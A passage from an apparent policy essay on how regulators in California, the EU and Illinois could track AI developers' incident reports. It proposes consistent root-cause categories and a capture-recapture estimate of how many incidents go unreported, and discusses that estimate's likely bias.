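Officials should record the cause of each incident using the same categories every year, so that they can see whether a developer repeats a mistake. The EU is better placed to do this than California because its Code of Practice already calls for a timeline and a root cause analysis, as the Future of Life Institute notes. A fall in repeated causes would suggest that developers were learning from their own incidents. To find out whether they learn from one another, an agency could send all of them an anonymized description of a fault, since there are so few, and ask three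 months later whether they had the same weakness and what they had changed.

Incidents that outsiders discover can show how much goes unreported. Suppose that developers report 40 incidents in a year, while auditors, victims and researchers independently find 20 that met the legal definition. If ten of those 20 were among the 40 reports, developers probably reported about half of all incidents, and the estimated total is

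40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. With numbers this small, the true share reported could be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. The method also assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find reported and unreported incidents. But they will mostly find conspicuous ones, which developers are also more likely to report, so the method will tend to underestimate the total. Illinois's auditors could reduce this bias by checking a random sample of developers' internal records.

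California could still create a baseline before it widens its law. It could ask developers to search their records from 2025 and 2026 for incidents that meet the new definition, much as Anthropic searched its tests. This would only work if developers had kept their logs, and GovAI recommends specifying what data they must preserve. Once the wider definition takes effect, each report should state whether the incident would have been reportable under the old one. Researchers could then separate the reports added by the new definition from a real change in the number of incidents.
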